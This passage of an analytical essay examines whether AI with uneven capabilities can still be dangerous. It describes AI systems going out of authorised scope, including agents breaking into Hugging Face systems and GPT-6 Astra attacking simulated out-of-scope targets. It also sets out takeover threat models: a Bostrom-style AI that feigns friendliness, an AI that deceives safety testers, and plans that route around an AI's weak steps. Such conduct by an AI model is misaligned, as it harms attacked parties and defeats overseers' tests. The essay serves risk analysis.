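METR found a similar contrast when it updated its work on time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026; summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

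A task can be messy and still have a clear outcome. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable piece of human help, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The job involved forms, accounts and Apple's approval, but the app was either in the store or not. The agents that failed at research had to judge the quality of their own work, which seems to be the harder part.

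These results show a wide gap between the two kinds of task, but they don't show that it is growing. Testing that would require giving similar open-ended tasks to models of different ages, and Kirgis and colleagues tested models from only a few months of 2026. Kapoor and his co-authors plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models. If the papers keep getting rejected while scores on verifiable tasks climb, the case for a growing gap will be much stronger. If the original authors start accepting the papers, the gap will have begun to close on the kind of work where Kapoor and his co-authors most expect it to last.

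## Do arguments for AI risk need an evenly capable system?

The best-known arguments for serious risk from AI require a system, or a group of systems, that is good enough at certain tasks, not one that is equally good at everything. The tasks differ from argument to argument. A weak spot weakens an argument if it falls on one of those tasks and no person, tool or other AI can make up for it. Brooks therefore moves too quickly from "AI is narrow" to "the danger is remote", though weak spots may still lower the risk.

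### Bostrom's superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most influential of these arguments in *Superintelligence* (2016, first published in 2014). He reasoned that people dominate the planet because our brains have some capabilities that other animals' brains lack. He argued that machines that surpassed us in general intelligence could become extremely powerful, and that we might not be able to control them.

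Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Read literally, this excludes any system with serious weak spots. But in his account of how an AI might take control of the world, the AI needs a narrower range of abilities. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the relevant chapter for a 2014 reading group, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to such an AI.

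| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

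By Bostrom's definition, an AI has a superpower only if it is substantially better at the task than the rest of the world put together, so a model that merely beats the best human hacker does not have the hacking superpower.

The AI does not need all six superpowers at the start, because one can produce the others. For example, an AI that is very good at AI research could give itself social skills. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that gets better and better at improving itself, until it does most of the work of improving it and acquires the superpowers it lacked. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and later acts in the open. Early weakness at social manipulation would only delay this. Weakness at AI research would be a bigger obstacle, although an AI with enough money or charm might get human researchers to do the work.

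Bostrom also thought that strength in a few narrow areas could be enough for an agent to eventually take over much of the accessible universe. But he was imagining a patient, careful agent with no opponents, so we can't infer much from this about whether an uneven AI could win against people who resist it.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the bolder claim that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions may give an AI a decisive advantage. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other groups through relatively small advantages in technology and planning. But Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a few hundred soldiers, also relied on interpreters, thousands of Indigenous allies and the effects of smallpox. The example is better evidence that a group with a few strengths can get others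 to supply what it lacks.

Other critics have questioned the link between intelligence and power. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom used "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction and planning. A jagged model with serious weak spots may lack intelligence in the first sense and be hard to place on a single scale, but it could still be an excellent planner.

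The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. Our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before modern humans appeared, without making them much more powerful. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to that between a person and a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse. This objection doesn't depend on jaggedness, since it would apply even to a perfectly even AI.

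### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, avoided much of this trouble by describing the dangerous system in terms of tasks. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities that make plans and understand the value of power.
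2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of them do seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage, say over a trillion dollars in total.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

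Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and the whole argument about 5%. If the first premise is true, the other five together had a probability of about 8% (0.05/0.65), so most of his doubt was about something other than what AI will be able to do. In May 2022 he raised his probability for the whole argument to more than 10%.

Unevenness affects the first premise most directly. That premise has three conditions, one of which is that the system has "advanced capabilities". Carlsmith meant that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system can consist of many smaller ones, and it need not count as "human-level AI", "AGI" or "superintelligence".

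The second condition, agentic planning, means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans to reach an objective. The third, strategic awareness, means that this model is good enough to work out what would follow from gaining power over people. Such a system could judge, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It would also have to use that knowledge in its plans, so a chatbot that only answers such questions well might not qualify. AlphaGo meets the second condition but not the third, because its model covers only the Go board.

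A weak spot at chess or reading clocks does not affect these arguments. But Carlsmith also required the system to automate its powerful tasks almost fully, and a weak spot inside one of those tasks can prevent that. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could code well but had not automated scientific research, because they were poor at judging what to do next. A system like that might still meet Carlsmith's requirement by automating hacking or persuasion, because he asked only for "some set" of tasks.

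Some people object that intelligence has too many dimensions for "more intelligent than humans" to mean anything. Carlsmith answered that houses also differ in many ways, yet a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. That comparison works for a system that is better than people at nearly everything. A jagged system has serious weaknesses alongside its strengths, so whether it is better than people depends on which abilities the situation requires.

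A system can meet the first premise without being dangerous. Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold, and wrote that some systems that met it would not be very threatening. Weak spots matter again in the fourth and fifth premises, because the systems have to gain power and keep it while people try to stop them.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether highly advanced AI would be a single agent. He noted that earlier studies had usually treated AI as the mind of a rational agent with goals. He started instead with how people make and use AI. Researchers develop systems that perform tasks, or services, and research and development is itself a collection of tasks that AI can gradually automate.

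Drexler expected AI development to lead to what he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of services that includes the service of developing new ones. If nobody had built a system for some task, the collection could build one. In a set of workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) wrote that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", meaning that the collection as a whole is general even if no single system in it is.

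An entry edited by Sotala (2020) on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources and time. Superhuman translation would count, even though it requires detailed knowledge of history, science and many other subjects. A service can therefore have extensive knowledge without having any continuing project of its own.

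A collection can be much more even than its members. Suppose system i succeeds at task t with probability pᵢ(t), and the software that connects the systems always picks the best one. The collection's success rate is then

P(t) = max over i of pᵢ(t)

Suppose a language model solves 90% of mathematics problems and predicts 10% of protein structures correctly, while a folding program solves none of the mathematics problems and predicts 90% of the structures. Together they reach 90% on both if software sends each problem to the right system. In practice the software will sometimes choose the wrong one, as models do when they call the wrong tool or ignore its result.

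Carlsmith described how people could assemble a planning agent from services. To automate a chief executive's long-term strategy, they could use one system to predict how a plan would affect earnings and a second to generate plans that score well on that prediction. A third could predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide the plan into tasks for further systems. None of the four is trying to run the company, but together they plan and act as an agent would.

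Drexler's framework doesn't require one broad agent, and it sets no upper limit on what AI can do. Four years later, he wrote that it still fitted AI development quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had expected.

The table shows how several weak spots would affect each account, if nothing made up for them.

| Weak spot | Bostrom's takeover scenario | Carlsmith's first premise | Drexler's services |
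|---|---|---|---|
| Reading clocks, playing chess | No real effect | No effect | Another service can do it |
| Judging which research to pursue | Blocks or slows self-improvement | Rules out research as a qualifying task, but not hacking | People still direct the development of new services |
| Keeping to a plan for weeks | Undermines strategizing | Undermines agentic planning for long projects | Little effect, since services are bounded |
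| Understanding its own situation | Undermines secret preparation | Strategic awareness fails | No effect |

### A plan that needs six skills

A takeover, like any complicated plan, needs several skills at once. Morris and colleagues wrote that catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack, rarely depends on one narrow skill. A simple model shows how much one weak skill can matter.

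Suppose a plan has six steps, each needing a different skill, and fails if any step fails. If step i succeeds with probability pᵢ and the steps are independent, the plan succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Suppose the AI succeeds 95% of the time at five of the steps and 10% of the time at the sixth. Its chance of completing the plan is 0.95⁵ × 0.1, or about 8%. If a person or a tool raises the weak step to 90%, the chance becomes 0.95⁵ × 0.9, or about 70%.

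Making the five strong steps perfect would raise the AI's chance of completing the plan only from 8% to 10%. A developer who improves only what the AI already does well therefore adds little to that chance, far less than a helper who covers its weak step. Evenness also matters when the average success rate stays the same. The AI averages about 81% across the six steps, and a system with that rate at every step would complete the plan about 28% of the time, rather than 8%.

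These figures assume that the AI gets one try at each step and cannot change the plan. The results can be very different without those assumptions.

| Situation | Success at the weak step | Success of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| One try, no help | 10% | 8% |
| Help from a person or tool | 90% | 70% |
| Ten independent tries, with no penalty for failing | 65% | 50% |
| Unlimited tries, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending the plan | 18% | 14% |
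| A different plan without the weak step | – | 77% |

Retries help only if failures are harmless, the AI can tell when it has succeeded, and the tries are independent. A 10% success rate may mean that the AI has a 10% chance on every try, or that it always succeeds in a tenth of situations and never in the others. In the second case, retrying in the same situation is useless.

Whether the steps are independent matters less. Without help, the plan can't succeed more often than its weakest step, so its chance of success is at most 10% however the steps are related. With help, the failure rates of the six steps add up to 35%, so the plan succeeds between 65% and 90% of the time.

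The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who relies on an AI's weak spots for safety, because an AI that knew what it was bad at could look for a plan that avoided those tasks. The model leaves out people's efforts to stop the plan, which could lower the chance of success at every step. Its numbers are invented, so it shows how a weak spot can matter but not how likely any real plan is to work.

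### Can people withhold the missing skill?

A system with serious weak spots will often need people to do what it cannot. Morris and colleagues argue that a very jagged AI may lack the breadth to carry out complex plans by itself. They say this dependence, and the closer supervision it would probably bring, arguably make a loss of control less likely than with an evenly capable system. People who do part of the work see what the system is doing, and they can ask questions, refuse or warn somebody else. In the six-step model, they could keep the plan's chance of success at 8% by not helping with the weak step.

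Morris and colleagues expect that jagged AI will more often complement workers than replace them, because people remain better at the tasks where it is weak. Companies would then keep staff who know how to do the work and could continue it if the company had to switch the AI off. Employers would have less reason to keep those staff if an AI system equalled people at everything.

But someone whom an AI pays to fill in a form, collect a parcel or make a phone call may not know that the task is part of a larger plan. Carlsmith noted that when a person's work does not really constrain the rest of a system, it may not matter whether a person or a machine does it. Companies also divide work so that few employees see the whole of a project, usually for good reasons.

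The help may also come from software. As AI systems become faster, people will slow them down more, and Carlsmith expected this to create pressure for more complete automation. Every company that uses AI has a commercial reason to find the steps that still need a person and automate them. If tools or specialist systems take over those steps, the protection disappears, even if nobody intends any harm.

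An AI system's dependence on people therefore protects us best when those people understand the purpose of the work and have the authority to stop it. A harmful research plan may need both a laboratory director who must approve each experiment and a contractor who labels samples, but only the director is a real obstacle to it.

### Will visible failures give warning?

An uneven AI that tried to do something dangerous might well bungle it. People could then investigate, fix the system or stop using it before a more capable one was built. Carlsmith thought less capable systems would be easier to anticipate and correct, and would have more reason to cooperate because they would find it harder to gain and keep power. The six-step model partly supports this hope. If half of all failures at the weak step ended the plan, even unlimited tries would raise its chance of success only to 14%.

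Measuring unevenness could give earlier warning. Morris and colleagues suggest tracking both the peaks and the floor of a model's capabilities. If a model's peak in finding software flaws rose quickly, banks and power companies would know to strengthen their defences. A rising floor would be a sign that the model was becoming able to combine its skills in complicated plans.

But a gap can close between one release and the next, as it did on ARC-AGI-3 within about two months. Anyone whose safety plan relied on such a weakness might have had only weeks to replace it. They would also have had to test for that weakness, and nobody tests every skill a harmful plan could use.

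A jagged system's performance on one task, good or bad, doesn't show how well it will do on a very different one. Brooks warned against inferring too much from one impressive performance, but it is just as easy to infer too much from a failure. Someone who sees a model miscount the letters in "strawberry" may conclude that it can't find a flaw in a bank's software, because a person who couldn't count to three couldn't find one.

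Carlsmith also warned that a system with strategic awareness and bad objectives might have a reason to do well in safety tests, since passing them would help it get deployed. If it could deceive its testers, they would see fewer of its failures. This problem arises only with systems that are good at understanding their situation and misleading people, so weaknesses in those skills help safety more than weaknesses in most others.

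### Do institutions set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a reason for calm that would hold even if AI had no weak spots. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They called their view a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. In the future they describe, AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, and controlling it is a growing part of people's work.

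They argue that an advance in AI affects the world only after passing through several stages, each with its own speed limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan illustrated the stages with programming. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product that uses them. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, people and organisations change how they work, which might lead to software tailored to each person.

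The later stages can be slow even when everyone wants the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues gave the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They think reforms could make drug testing faster, but people would have to design and agree on them.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor separate their claim about economic effects from their claim about safety, and a reader can accept either one and reject the other. The economic claim is that better models will not remove the barriers to adoption. The safety claim is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving it the right objectives, and that controlling it doesn't seem especially hard.

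The guide also says that neither claim depends on AI progress stalling. Many limits on an AI system's power, such as laws, access to equipment and people's decisions, are external, so the system could not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore thought it was a mistake to become more sympathetic to their view because GPT-5 had been disappointing. Jaggedness can still add to the delay. In a debate with Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, Kapoor gave the jagged frontier as one reason he expected slow change, according to the account in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*.

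Two of their predictions also bear on Bostrom's superpowers. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think a chess engine gains a huge advantage from computation, whereas a good team of forecasters already gets almost all it can out of the available information. If they are right, there may be little room for superpowers in strategizing and social manipulation, but the possibility of superpowers in hacking and technology research would be unaffected.

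Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so it would be strange if we had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes much more from our tools and training than from our biology, and that AI will improve those tools too. The two sides therefore disagree about whom to compare AI with, which matters because an AI might greatly outperform unaided people but only slightly outperform people who use AI.

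*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control is sufficient without alignment. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

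The most serious difficulty is that the risk may not depend on the average pace of adoption. Hospitals could take twenty years to reorganise around AI while a few companies or governments gave it wide powers within months. Carlsmith expected some developers and users to be less cautious than others, and his argument requires only that some of them use the wrong systems. Slow institutions are more reassuring about harms that have to pass through them, such as a dangerous drug reaching patients, than about cyberattacks, which need nobody's approval.

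Institutions can also react. In the comments on the 2014 reading guide, one person worried about an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it acquired a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets first, and anyone who wanted to buy shares would have to turn up in person and sign on paper. Its trading skill would then be useless, because it depends on people giving the AI access to the markets. But governments would have to notice in time and be willing to accept the disruption.

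The two sides agree on more than these exchanges suggest. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a statement with co-authors from both sides, supported openness from developers, independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. Kapoor and colleagues now also prioritize resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect very capable models to be widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on every model behaving well.

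### Specialised and non-agentic AI

If people can choose what kind of AI to build, they might deliberately build systems that are weak at dangerous tasks. Carlsmith considered a system that was very good at one kind of scientific research but poor at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy. It seemed to him about as useful for curing cancer as a more general system, and much less dangerous. Such a system would also be easier to make safe, and a failure would do less harm.

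For protein structures and weather forecasts, users lose almost nothing by choosing a specialist system such as AlphaFold or GenCast, and neither of these makes plans or represents the possibility of being shut down. In programming and mathematics, users would get worse results from a specialist than from a general system.

The weak spots of today's general models were not designed to make them safe, and one of the models' greatest strengths is coding, which is closely related to hacking and AI research. Someone designing an uneven system to be safe would choose very different strengths and weaknesses.

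Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his co-authors would remove an AI system's agency instead of its breadth. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, stating how uncertain the answers were. Researchers could use it to speed up science, including work on AI safety. It could also serve as a guardrail, checking what companies' AI agents were about to do.

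Scientist AI could be broadly and evenly capable. It might have the knowledge required for what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, but it would not act on plans of its own. The proposal is therefore meant to keep the second condition of his first premise from being met. If developers could keep agency out, this would work equally well for even and jagged systems.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre objects to a combination of properties. He defines AGI as a system that is at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. *Keep the Future Human* calls for a ban on building systems that combine all three until developers can guarantee that they are secure. Meanwhile, people could use what Aguirre calls Tool AI, which would bring many of the benefits and remain under human control. Under this proposal, a protein-folding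 program can be as intelligent within its field as its makers like, because it is neither general nor autonomous.

The main objection to these proposals is that buyers want autonomy. Carlsmith quoted the writer Gwern Branwen's observation that people want to be at their destination without driving, not to get good advice about the route. Similarly, a company that asks for a business plan usually wants somebody to carry it out. Critics of Drexler's framework argued that although services can do everything the productive economy needs, a person who simply wants to be richer would pay a great deal for an agent that earned money without supervision.

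Buyers also want generality. Carlsmith gave several reasons:

- A factory with specialised robots may have to replace them whenever it changes its product.
- One assistant who handles email, appointments and travel is easier to work with than three who have to coordinate.
- For jobs with little training data, such as designing a railway system, the best method may be to train a general model first and specialise it afterwards.

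He used the iPhone to illustrate both sides. Its camera and flashlight are worse than the best standalone ones, which is a reason to specialise, but people carry the phone because one device is more convenient than four.

An agent can also emerge even if a system's developers didn't set out to build one. Carlsmith wrote that if the cheapest way to make a good table is to use flammable wood, then demand for tables creates an incentive to make flammable ones. Similarly, the cheapest way to train a system to answer questions well might produce one that plans. Anyone with a good question-answering system can also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and using ordinary software to carry out the answer.

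Carlsmith was cautious about this reasoning because people have often wrongly assumed that a machine would need the same abilities as a person to do the same task. For example, writing complex code once seemed to require high-level planning, but he was unsure whether GPT-3-like systems did any. He would be substantially comforted if planning agents turned out not to be especially useful.

Demand for autonomy counts against a forecast that AI will stay specialised and closely directed without intervention. It counts less against Aguirre, who wants governments to forbid a product he expects companies to build, or against Bengio and his co-authors, who propose a guardrail because others may build agents anyway. Their proposals depend on whether governments can make and enforce such rules, and on how much performance people would give up. Protein folding and weather forecasting show that this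 loss can be close to zero. Nobody has yet shown that a collection of tools can run a company or conduct a research project from start to finish without becoming an agent.

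## Can a system with weak spots still be dangerous?

A system with weak spots can be dangerous if it is very good at one step of a harmful plan and someone else can do the rest. A plan that needs six skills will usually fail if a single AI has to supply them all and is bad at one. But an attacker who already has five of the skills needs help only with the sixth, so the AI's weakness at the others doesn't matter. A strong skill can also do harm even when there is no attacker, if the system uses it without permission or if the skill leads people to trust the system with other work that it does badly.

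### A drug-discovery program with its aim reversed

Even a specialist system can raise this worry. In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare diseases, to give a talk on how people might misuse drug-design software. The company's program, MegaSyn, generates new molecules and scores them on their predicted effects, and its users normally steer it away from poisonous ones.

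Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues reversed that aim and left the program running overnight. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the program proposed about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. The researchers described the experiment in a 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

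MegaSyn is a very narrow program. It makes no plans and doesn't need to, because a person chooses its aim. Urbina said the run was no different from the company's usual search for drugs. If a program can predict toxicity well enough to avoid it, people can also use the program to find toxic molecules.

Still, turning a list of molecules into a weapon would take much more work. The toxicity figures were predictions, and the researchers tested none of the molecules. Anyone who wanted to use one would have to find out whether chemists could make it, then get the materials and produce it without having an accident or being caught by the police. MegaSyn doesn't help with any of these steps. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, pointed out that past weapons programmes have repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana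 Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating molecules this quickly could still speed up weapons development.

Both may be right, since a faster first stage mainly helps people who can already manage the later ones. The danger then depends largely on who has access. Urbina and his co-authors proposed checking users' credentials before giving them sensitive models or data, and limiting how many molecules each user could generate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such rules could be premature before somebody showed that the software helps people make weapons.

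### Cyber capability in 2026

Cyberattacks usually require no laboratory work. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its makers didn't intend. A model that can write an exploit can often run it too. Flaws that the makers don't yet know about are called zero-days, because they have had no time to fix them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, rates models High or Critical if they pass certain thresholds. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

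- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. It then concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while strengthening its safeguards.

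The table compares Astra with its predecessor. The first four rows come from OpenAI's launch announcement. The last row comes from Irregular, an outside security company, whose results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an account of the model's safety tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Write exploits for known browser flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
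| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same, for 20 recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Write exploits for known flaws in many kinds of software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program works without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 15% (34 of 226) | 38% (86 of 226) |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench probably came partly from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded with a different one it recalled from training. The recent flaws are a better test because they became public after Astra's training data ended. The exact scores on these flaws are less certain. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer of the benchmark's limits, and Astra scored 31.5% according to the system card. Even by those figures, Astra scored nearly three times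 as high.

OpenAI's own experts also told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, without suggesting how. Astra had a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours. The version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, but Astra adapted the exploit to the public release in another 12 hours. It wrote an exploit for the operating system in no more than 12 hours.

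Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra found serious zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with every available protection). Astra also solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical rating therefore seems to rest mainly on the tests that OpenAI's own staff supervised.

### Why safety frameworks set thresholds by domain

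OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. Morris and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use their safety frameworks in this way, to look for capability peaks in particular fields.

Each kind of harm has its own obstacles, and a useful test has to cover them. OpenAI believes that a novice trying to create a known biological threat would struggle most with practical laboratory skills, so its tests for the High level in biology include questions about failed experiments and knowledge that scientists rarely write down. Astra passed the thresholds on three of the four tests.

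On one of those three, Astra answered 63.3% of the questions correctly, below the 80% threshold. But it refused many of the others, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90.0%. This makes sense in a safety test, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, and somebody might later get past the refusal.

A model reaches the Critical level in biology if it can help experts create something new or can complete the whole process without people. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests. On an older test, its DNA designs beat those of a free specialist program only 11% of the time. A model can therefore be Critical in one field and still perform much worse than a free program in another.

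Safeguards also differ by field. A model that can write exploits needs checks that distinguish an attacker from a company testing its own software. A model that can troubleshoot experiments with viruses needs rules about which experiments to discuss. A single overall capability level would give a developer little guidance on either safeguard.

The third reason is that an average can hide a model's strength in one area. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9 and Astra scored 61.2. Those scores are almost the same, but OpenAI rated Sol High in cybersecurity and Astra Critical. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than both on the index, with 65.7. Yet it solved 30.4% of the tasks on ExploitGym, compared with Astra's 42.4%, even though OpenAI used a version of the Claude model with fewer safeguards. A regulator who put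 the strictest cyber controls on the model with the highest index score would have wrongly chosen Fable over Astra.

Averaging explains part of this. Suppose an index averages ten tests and a model gains 33.5 points on one of them, as Astra did on the recent flaws. The index rises by only 3.35 points, and a drop of about 3.7 points on each of the other nine would cancel the gain. If the index contains no test of the dangerous skill, it may not move at all.

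Thresholds by domain have a similar gap, since they cover only the fields a developer has thought to include. They also depend on judgement. OpenAI based the provisional thresholds for its three newest biology tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them.

### Skill without matching judgement

A skilled system can also do harm by going too far in pursuit of an ordinary goal. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay figure in Jewish legend that follows orders without understanding what its master wants. They describe a model that is superhuman in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to work safely.

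In an OpenAI incident before the release of Astra, agents that were supposed to be solving ExploitGym problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI used the incident to design a new test. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure, outside the model's authorised scope (the systems it may attack). The model should leave that target alone, however often it fails at the real problem.

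OpenAI reported at Astra's launch that GPT-5.6 Sol went outside its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. In the company's other documents, Sol's figure is between 55% and 60%, depending on the version of the test, and Astra's is always zero. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of cases, so it nearly always failed, but it did not cheat. These tests left out the production safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, so Sol's figures do not describe normal use.

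OpenAI had not trained Astra on traps built for this test, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and that training apparently carried over. Sol and Astra came out about two months apart, so developers can sometimes correct a serious weakness in judgement quickly, even while the skill that makes the weakness dangerous is growing.

One test can't show that the weakness is gone. OpenAI acknowledged that this one involved only two planted services and gives limited evidence about other tasks. A score of zero also doesn't rule out occasional failures. A model that went out of scope in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of staying in scope for all 300 runs (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

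A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different result. AISI simulated difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked such targets in only 2 of 500 runs. Clear rules evidently help a lot, but whoever writes them has to foresee what the model might try.

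AISI examined Astra's written reasoning in a group of runs where a violation was especially likely. Astra had considered the scope in all of them, so it did not go out of scope by oversight. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. It often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better with real targets. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before going out of scope. AISI is running more experiments to test how much Astra's suspicion affects its behaviour.

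Some violations also occur during ordinary work. OpenAI had Astra and Sol repeat the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. A monitoring program flagged seriously unauthorised or deceptive behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags. OpenAI cautioned that its employees' tasks differ from its customers'.

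Long assignments seem to be harder. In another test, Astra worked through a series of related tasks, and its permissions often changed without the user mentioning it. With five tasks between the first and the last, it committed a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs. With ten, it did so in 19.7%. None of the violations was severe.

### Trusting a system because it excels elsewhere

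People can also misjudge a system with weak spots. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a model excel in one area may overestimate how well it does at its weakest tasks and trust it too much. Brooks had described the same mistake in 2017.

Morris and colleagues did not measure this effect, but the experiment at Boston Consulting Group showed how misplaced reliance can harm performance. On the misleading brand problem, consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it, and worst if they had also received an introduction to writing prompts. That training may have made them more confident in GPT-4 without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

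But the experiment doesn't show why the consultants relied on GPT-4. Some may have been impressed by its other work, while others may have wanted to save effort. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing people different samples of a model's work and then seeing which new tasks they trusted it with.

Overtrust is a safety problem because many safeguards depend on a person checking what the system does. An engineer who has watched a model find a hundred real flaws may approve its next change to a hospital's network without reading it. If so, the system's dependence on people offers much less protection than it seems to.

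Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish each model's strengths and weaknesses, and that models warn users when a task falls in a weak area, though they acknowledge that such information might confuse people. Models have already become better at giving a simpler kind of warning. OpenAI tested models on tasks that normally require a web search, with the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol's final answer failed to mention the missing tool 77.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for Astra's. But a missing tool is easy for a model to detect, and it is much harder to warn users about errors the model hasn't detected, such as GPT-6.1 Sol's rare mistakes in very long sums.

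### What limits the harm

Defenders can use the same strengths as attackers. After OpenAI's experts finished their tests, they had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and the company sent the findings to the software's maintainers. At launch, the public could use Astra to review code and fix flaws, but it refused to write exploits, even to confirm that a flaw was real. OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

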